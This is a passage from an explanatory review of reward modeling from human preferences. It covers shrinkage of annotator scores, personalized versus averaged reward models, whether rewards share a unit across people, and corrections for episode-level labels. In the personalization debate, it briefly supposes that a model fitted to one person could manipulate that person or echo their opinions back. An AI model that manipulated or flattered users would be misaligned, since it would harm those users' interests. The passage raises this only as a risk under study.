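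Suppose the average slope is 10, the variance between people is 9 and one annotator's fitted slope is 16. If the sampling variance is 3, the weight w on the annotator's own slope is 0.75 and the final slope is 14.5. If the annotator gave fewer ratings and the sampling variance is 27, w is 0.25 and the final slope is 11.5.

On PRISM, separate lines without shrinkage reduced the typical prediction error by 7.0%, which is most of the 8.6% improvement described earlier. Shrinkage matters most for people with few ratings. Shrunken lines beat a single common line once each person had given five ratings, while unshrunken lines needed about 20. At around three ratings, the shrunken lines also did worse than the common one. The gain was 7.6% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones.

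As long as all the slopes are positive, PEBS ranks responses for every person in the same order as the shared model does. It therefore cannot learn that one person likes short answers and another likes long ones. Averaging the personal lines doesn't change the order either, because the average of rising lines also rises. PEBS can correct the size of rewards, but not a ranking that pooling has reversed.

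The method also failed in some settings. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. On MultiPref, which has ordered preferences instead of continuous ratings, Raj's formula predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj also trained models to predict the coherence scores in HelpSteer2 and fitted a separate line for each cluster of prompts. This reduced the error by 42% for a model based on Phi-3, but increased it by 171% for one based on Llama 3 8B and by 110% for one based on Yi 1.5. A developer should therefore check the corrected scores on held-out ratings before using them.

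Learning rankings that differ between people requires more flexible individual models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a small set of features from everyone's comparisons, then giving each person their own weights on those features. With 1,000 people and 4,096 raw features, separate linear models would have about 4.1 million parameters in total. If ten shared features are enough, the total falls to about 51,000.

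Data from other people can improve the shared features, but each person's weights depend on that person's own comparisons. Park and colleagues prove that the remaining loss in reward can be as large as a multiple of √(k/n), where k is the number of shared features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Adding more annotators cannot reduce this loss. A less demanding option is to sort people into clusters and train one model for each. More clusters reduce the bias from mixing people with different preferences but leave less data for each model.

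Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tried to avoid training a model for each new person. Their transformer, a type of neural network, takes a few of the person's comparisons as input and predicts the next one. They prove that it can remain biased however many comparisons it is given, and that adding response times removes the bias. The proof covers a one-layer network that combines the examples in a fixed linear way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, many comparisons from one person determine that person's reward gaps, so the remaining bias seems to come from this simple network rather than from the use of comparisons.

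### Averaging individual rewards

Once a developer has a reward model for each person or group, they can correct the population average. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the models' rewards, relabelling the comparison data with the result and training as usual. This avoids the Jensen gap because it averages estimated reward differences rather than probabilities. The method also uses pairs that people disagree on, which the unanimous-label loss discards. However, it requires additional training and storing several models.

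The new labels should be probabilities, because hard labels would exaggerate the gaps between responses, as majority labels do. In the three-response example, the mean rewards are 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. The new labels are therefore σ(0.5) = 62% for A over B, σ(2) = 88% for A over C and σ(1.5) = 82% for B over C. A single Bradley-Terry model fits all three labels exactly and ranks A first.

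Raj combined relabelling with PEBS and trained new policies by direct preference optimization. Accuracy on people the models had not seen rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model in a single run and 12.9 points for a Mistral model over seven runs. Since PEBS doesn't change anyone's ranking, some of this gain may come from replacing inconsistent human labels with the shared model's more consistent ones.

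Shrinkage can bias the population average if a minority supplies fewer labels. Suppose 80% of people have a gap of 1 and 20% have a gap of −3, so the true mean is 0.2 and the variance between people is 2.56. If the sampling variance is 0.64 for majority members and 10.24 for minority members, the weights w on their own estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. PEBS also gives precise estimates more influence on the population average it shrinks towards, which is 0.94 here. The minority's estimated gap moves from −3 to 0.15, and the mean of all the estimates is 0.82. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when their views matter for policy. To estimate the population mean, it is better to average the unshrunken estimates, provided they are unbiased, and to use shrinkage only to predict individuals.

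### Whether people's rewards share a unit

Averaging people's rewards makes sense only if one unit of reward means the same for everyone. The Bradley-Terry model bases the unit on how consistently a person chooses, so someone whose rewards for two responses differ by 1 picks the one they prefer 73% of the time. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that such frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. For example, annotators might reject a spelling mistake 98% of the time and a wrong medicine dose only 73% of the time, because the wrong dose is harder to spot. The model would then give the spelling mistake a reward gap about four times as large. The paper also reports that Bradley-Terry models poorly predicted annotators' direct judgments of value.

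The choice of unit can change the winner. In the three-response example, one could instead rescale each person's rewards so that their least favourite response gets 0 and their favourite gets 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of annotators, original rewards | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second half, original rewards | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mean of original rewards | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| First half, rescaled | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
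| Second half, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Mean of rescaled rewards | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

Rescaling the rewards changes the winner from A to B. The Borda count also favours B, so whether standard training made a mistake depends on how the rewards are scaled.

Collecting more comparisons would not make scores comparable across people, because annotators do not compare one person's satisfaction with another's. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a similar problem with domains. If annotators compare responses only within a domain, such as code, the data provide no basis for comparing scores across domains. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), a work of economic theory, holds that people's utilities are comparable precisely when they can all be expressed in a common unit. It shows that valuing everyone's welfare in money at the same reference prices does not guarantee comparability.

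Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the lowest individual reward through the mean to the highest. Rules other than the mean require rewards to have a common zero point as well as a common unit. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group might rank responses by their lowest individual reward. This puts B first in the example, because A's lowest is −2 and B's is 1.5. But adding 4 to all the second group's rewards raises A's lowest to 2 and puts A first, without changing any of that group's choices.

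Quality labels such as "acceptable" and "good" could put people's ratings on a common scale if everyone understood the labels the same way. Otherwise, the developer can recalculate the ranking with several plausible units for comparing people's preferences. If the winner stays the same, the choice of unit doesn't matter for that decision. If the winner changes, someone has to decide how much weight each person's preferences get.

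### Corrections for episodes

The simplest correction for comparisons of long episodes is to have annotators compare shorter segments, because long segments push the total reward gap onto the flat part of the sigmoid. Suppose one assistant has the same small advantage on every turn. If each judgment costs the same regardless of segment length, a label is most informative when the total gap is about 2.4. If the cost grows with length, the best gap is about 1.5. Annotators would choose the better segment 92% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so a developer can shorten the segments until a pilot shows agreement between 82% and 92%. With an advantage of 0.3 per turn, the best length is eight turns in the first case and five in the second. The calculation assumes that people can judge a segment without seeing the rest of the episode.

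When only episode totals are available, labeling a few individual moments can supply the missing information. In the earlier case where every error leads to exactly one correction, the totals show only that an error and its correction are worth −1 together. If annotators rate 25 corrections at an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1, then a correction is worth 2, with a standard error of 0.2. An error must then be worth −3, with about the same uncertainty if the totals are precise. As in the design for annotator groups, the developer needs to label only one of the two, either errors or corrections. Labels are most useful for moments that nearly always occur together, because the totals cannot separate their values.

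Signals that people give without being asked can also guide the division of a total. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 1,656 recorded conversations that lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants said how positive they had felt. An image classifier judged from the video whether the listener looked positive after each turn, which gave that turn a score of 1 or 0. The reward model reads only text, and its loss combines the two sources:

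loss = λ × (survey score − sum of turn rewards)² + (1 − λ) × average of (face score − turn reward)²

To save computation, the team estimated the sum from a random sample of turns. They then used each reward model to train Llama 2, and asked crowd workers which chatbots they would want to use again:

| Training signal | Squared error in predicting the survey score | Extra reward for turns followed by a positive face | Would use the chatbot again |
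|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | – | – | 28% |
| Survey score only | 172 | 0.007 | 11% |
| Faces only | 1,546 | 0.256 | 26% |
| Both | 177 | 0.063 | 42% |

With the survey score alone, the model gave nearly the same reward to every turn, and training the chatbot on those rewards made it less popular. Adding facial expressions made the rewards vary more between turns, and the model still predicted the survey score almost as accurately. The combined model also did best on six of eight measures of conversation quality. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A listener may also smile out of politeness, so the method could reward charm over substance. The later *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* instead uses a language model to divide the score among turns.

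If people do not judge a conversation by adding up its turns, training on the combined loss will produce a compromise that matches neither the turn ratings nor the overall score. The test described earlier, which compares the two kinds of rating, should therefore be run first.

### Correct the average or personalize

These corrections all aim for a better average, except when the developer keeps the individual models separate. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the average is the wrong target because it describes a user who may not exist. If one person wants a formal proof and another wants an intuitive analogy, neither is wrong, but a model trained on a corrected average still gives both the same answer. In the earlier example with two groups and a compromise response, separate policies had a much higher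 mean reward than a shared one.

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and none lose. The evidence cited is a gain of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing tasks. But it is easier to check whether a model predicts how someone writes than whether it has learned what they value. The claim that nobody loses also requires accurate individual models, and PEBS made predictions worse for more than a quarter of raters. People's answers can be unstable too, as in the PRISM cases where the same person gave identical exchanges very different scores. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable and that a model can treat the others with more caution.

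Personalizing a model for each user is less expensive than it used to be, because a developer can store a small set of changes for each user instead of a whole model. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of such variants from one graphics processor. The bigger obstacle is that most users supply few judgments.

The harder objections concern safety and accountability. A model fitted to one person's values and weaknesses could manipulate that person or repeat their opinions back to them, and billions of different models would be difficult to audit. Gârbacea accepts these risks but argues that a single model also influences people, by making them more alike. The paper cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That is evidence of harm from uniformity, but it doesn't make the two risks equal, because a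 uniform model can't be tailored to one person's weaknesses.

As a compromise, Gârbacea proposes personalizing behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, length and technical level. Accuracy, safety and harm to other people would follow the same rules for everyone, and sensitive topics would need safeguards. Shirali and colleagues likewise see a case for a single policy where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

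This division settles much of the dispute, but developers still need the average. People disagree about which requests are harmful, so a universal safety rule has to combine their judgments. A new user has no history, so a personalized model has to start from the population average. Even one person's labels mix judgments made in different moods and situations, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them compresses that person's strong preferences in the same way. Developers should use additional labels to learn individual preferences where style is concerned, and to measure disagreement and correct the average where rules are shared.

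### Matching the correction to the data

| Available data | Correction | What it can recover | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons | Sign estimator | The order of the mean rewards, if disagreement is symmetric | Lopsided disagreement |
| Anonymous comparisons and two quality labels per response | Anchor method | The mean and spread of opinions, if they are normally distributed | Labels from AI models may not reflect human disagreement |
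| At least two linked labels per person | Variance-corrected loss | The mean gap, if disagreement is mild | Multiple solutions when the variance is high |
| One label from every group on each pair | Unanimous-label loss | The mean gap, if members of a group agree | Discards most contested pairs |
| Many anonymous comparisons and a small sample with known groups | Hybrid design (proposed here) | The mean gap for one kind of choice | Wrong group shares |
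| At least five ratings per person | Shrinkage | How each person uses the rating scale | Leaves rankings unchanged |
| Many comparisons per person | Individual models, kept separate or averaged | Individual rankings and the mean reward | People's rewards may not share a unit |
| Comparisons of long episodes | Shorter segments | Smaller differences between moments | Loss of context |
| Episode totals and some labels or signals for moments | Combined loss | The rewards of moments that occur together | People may not add up moments |
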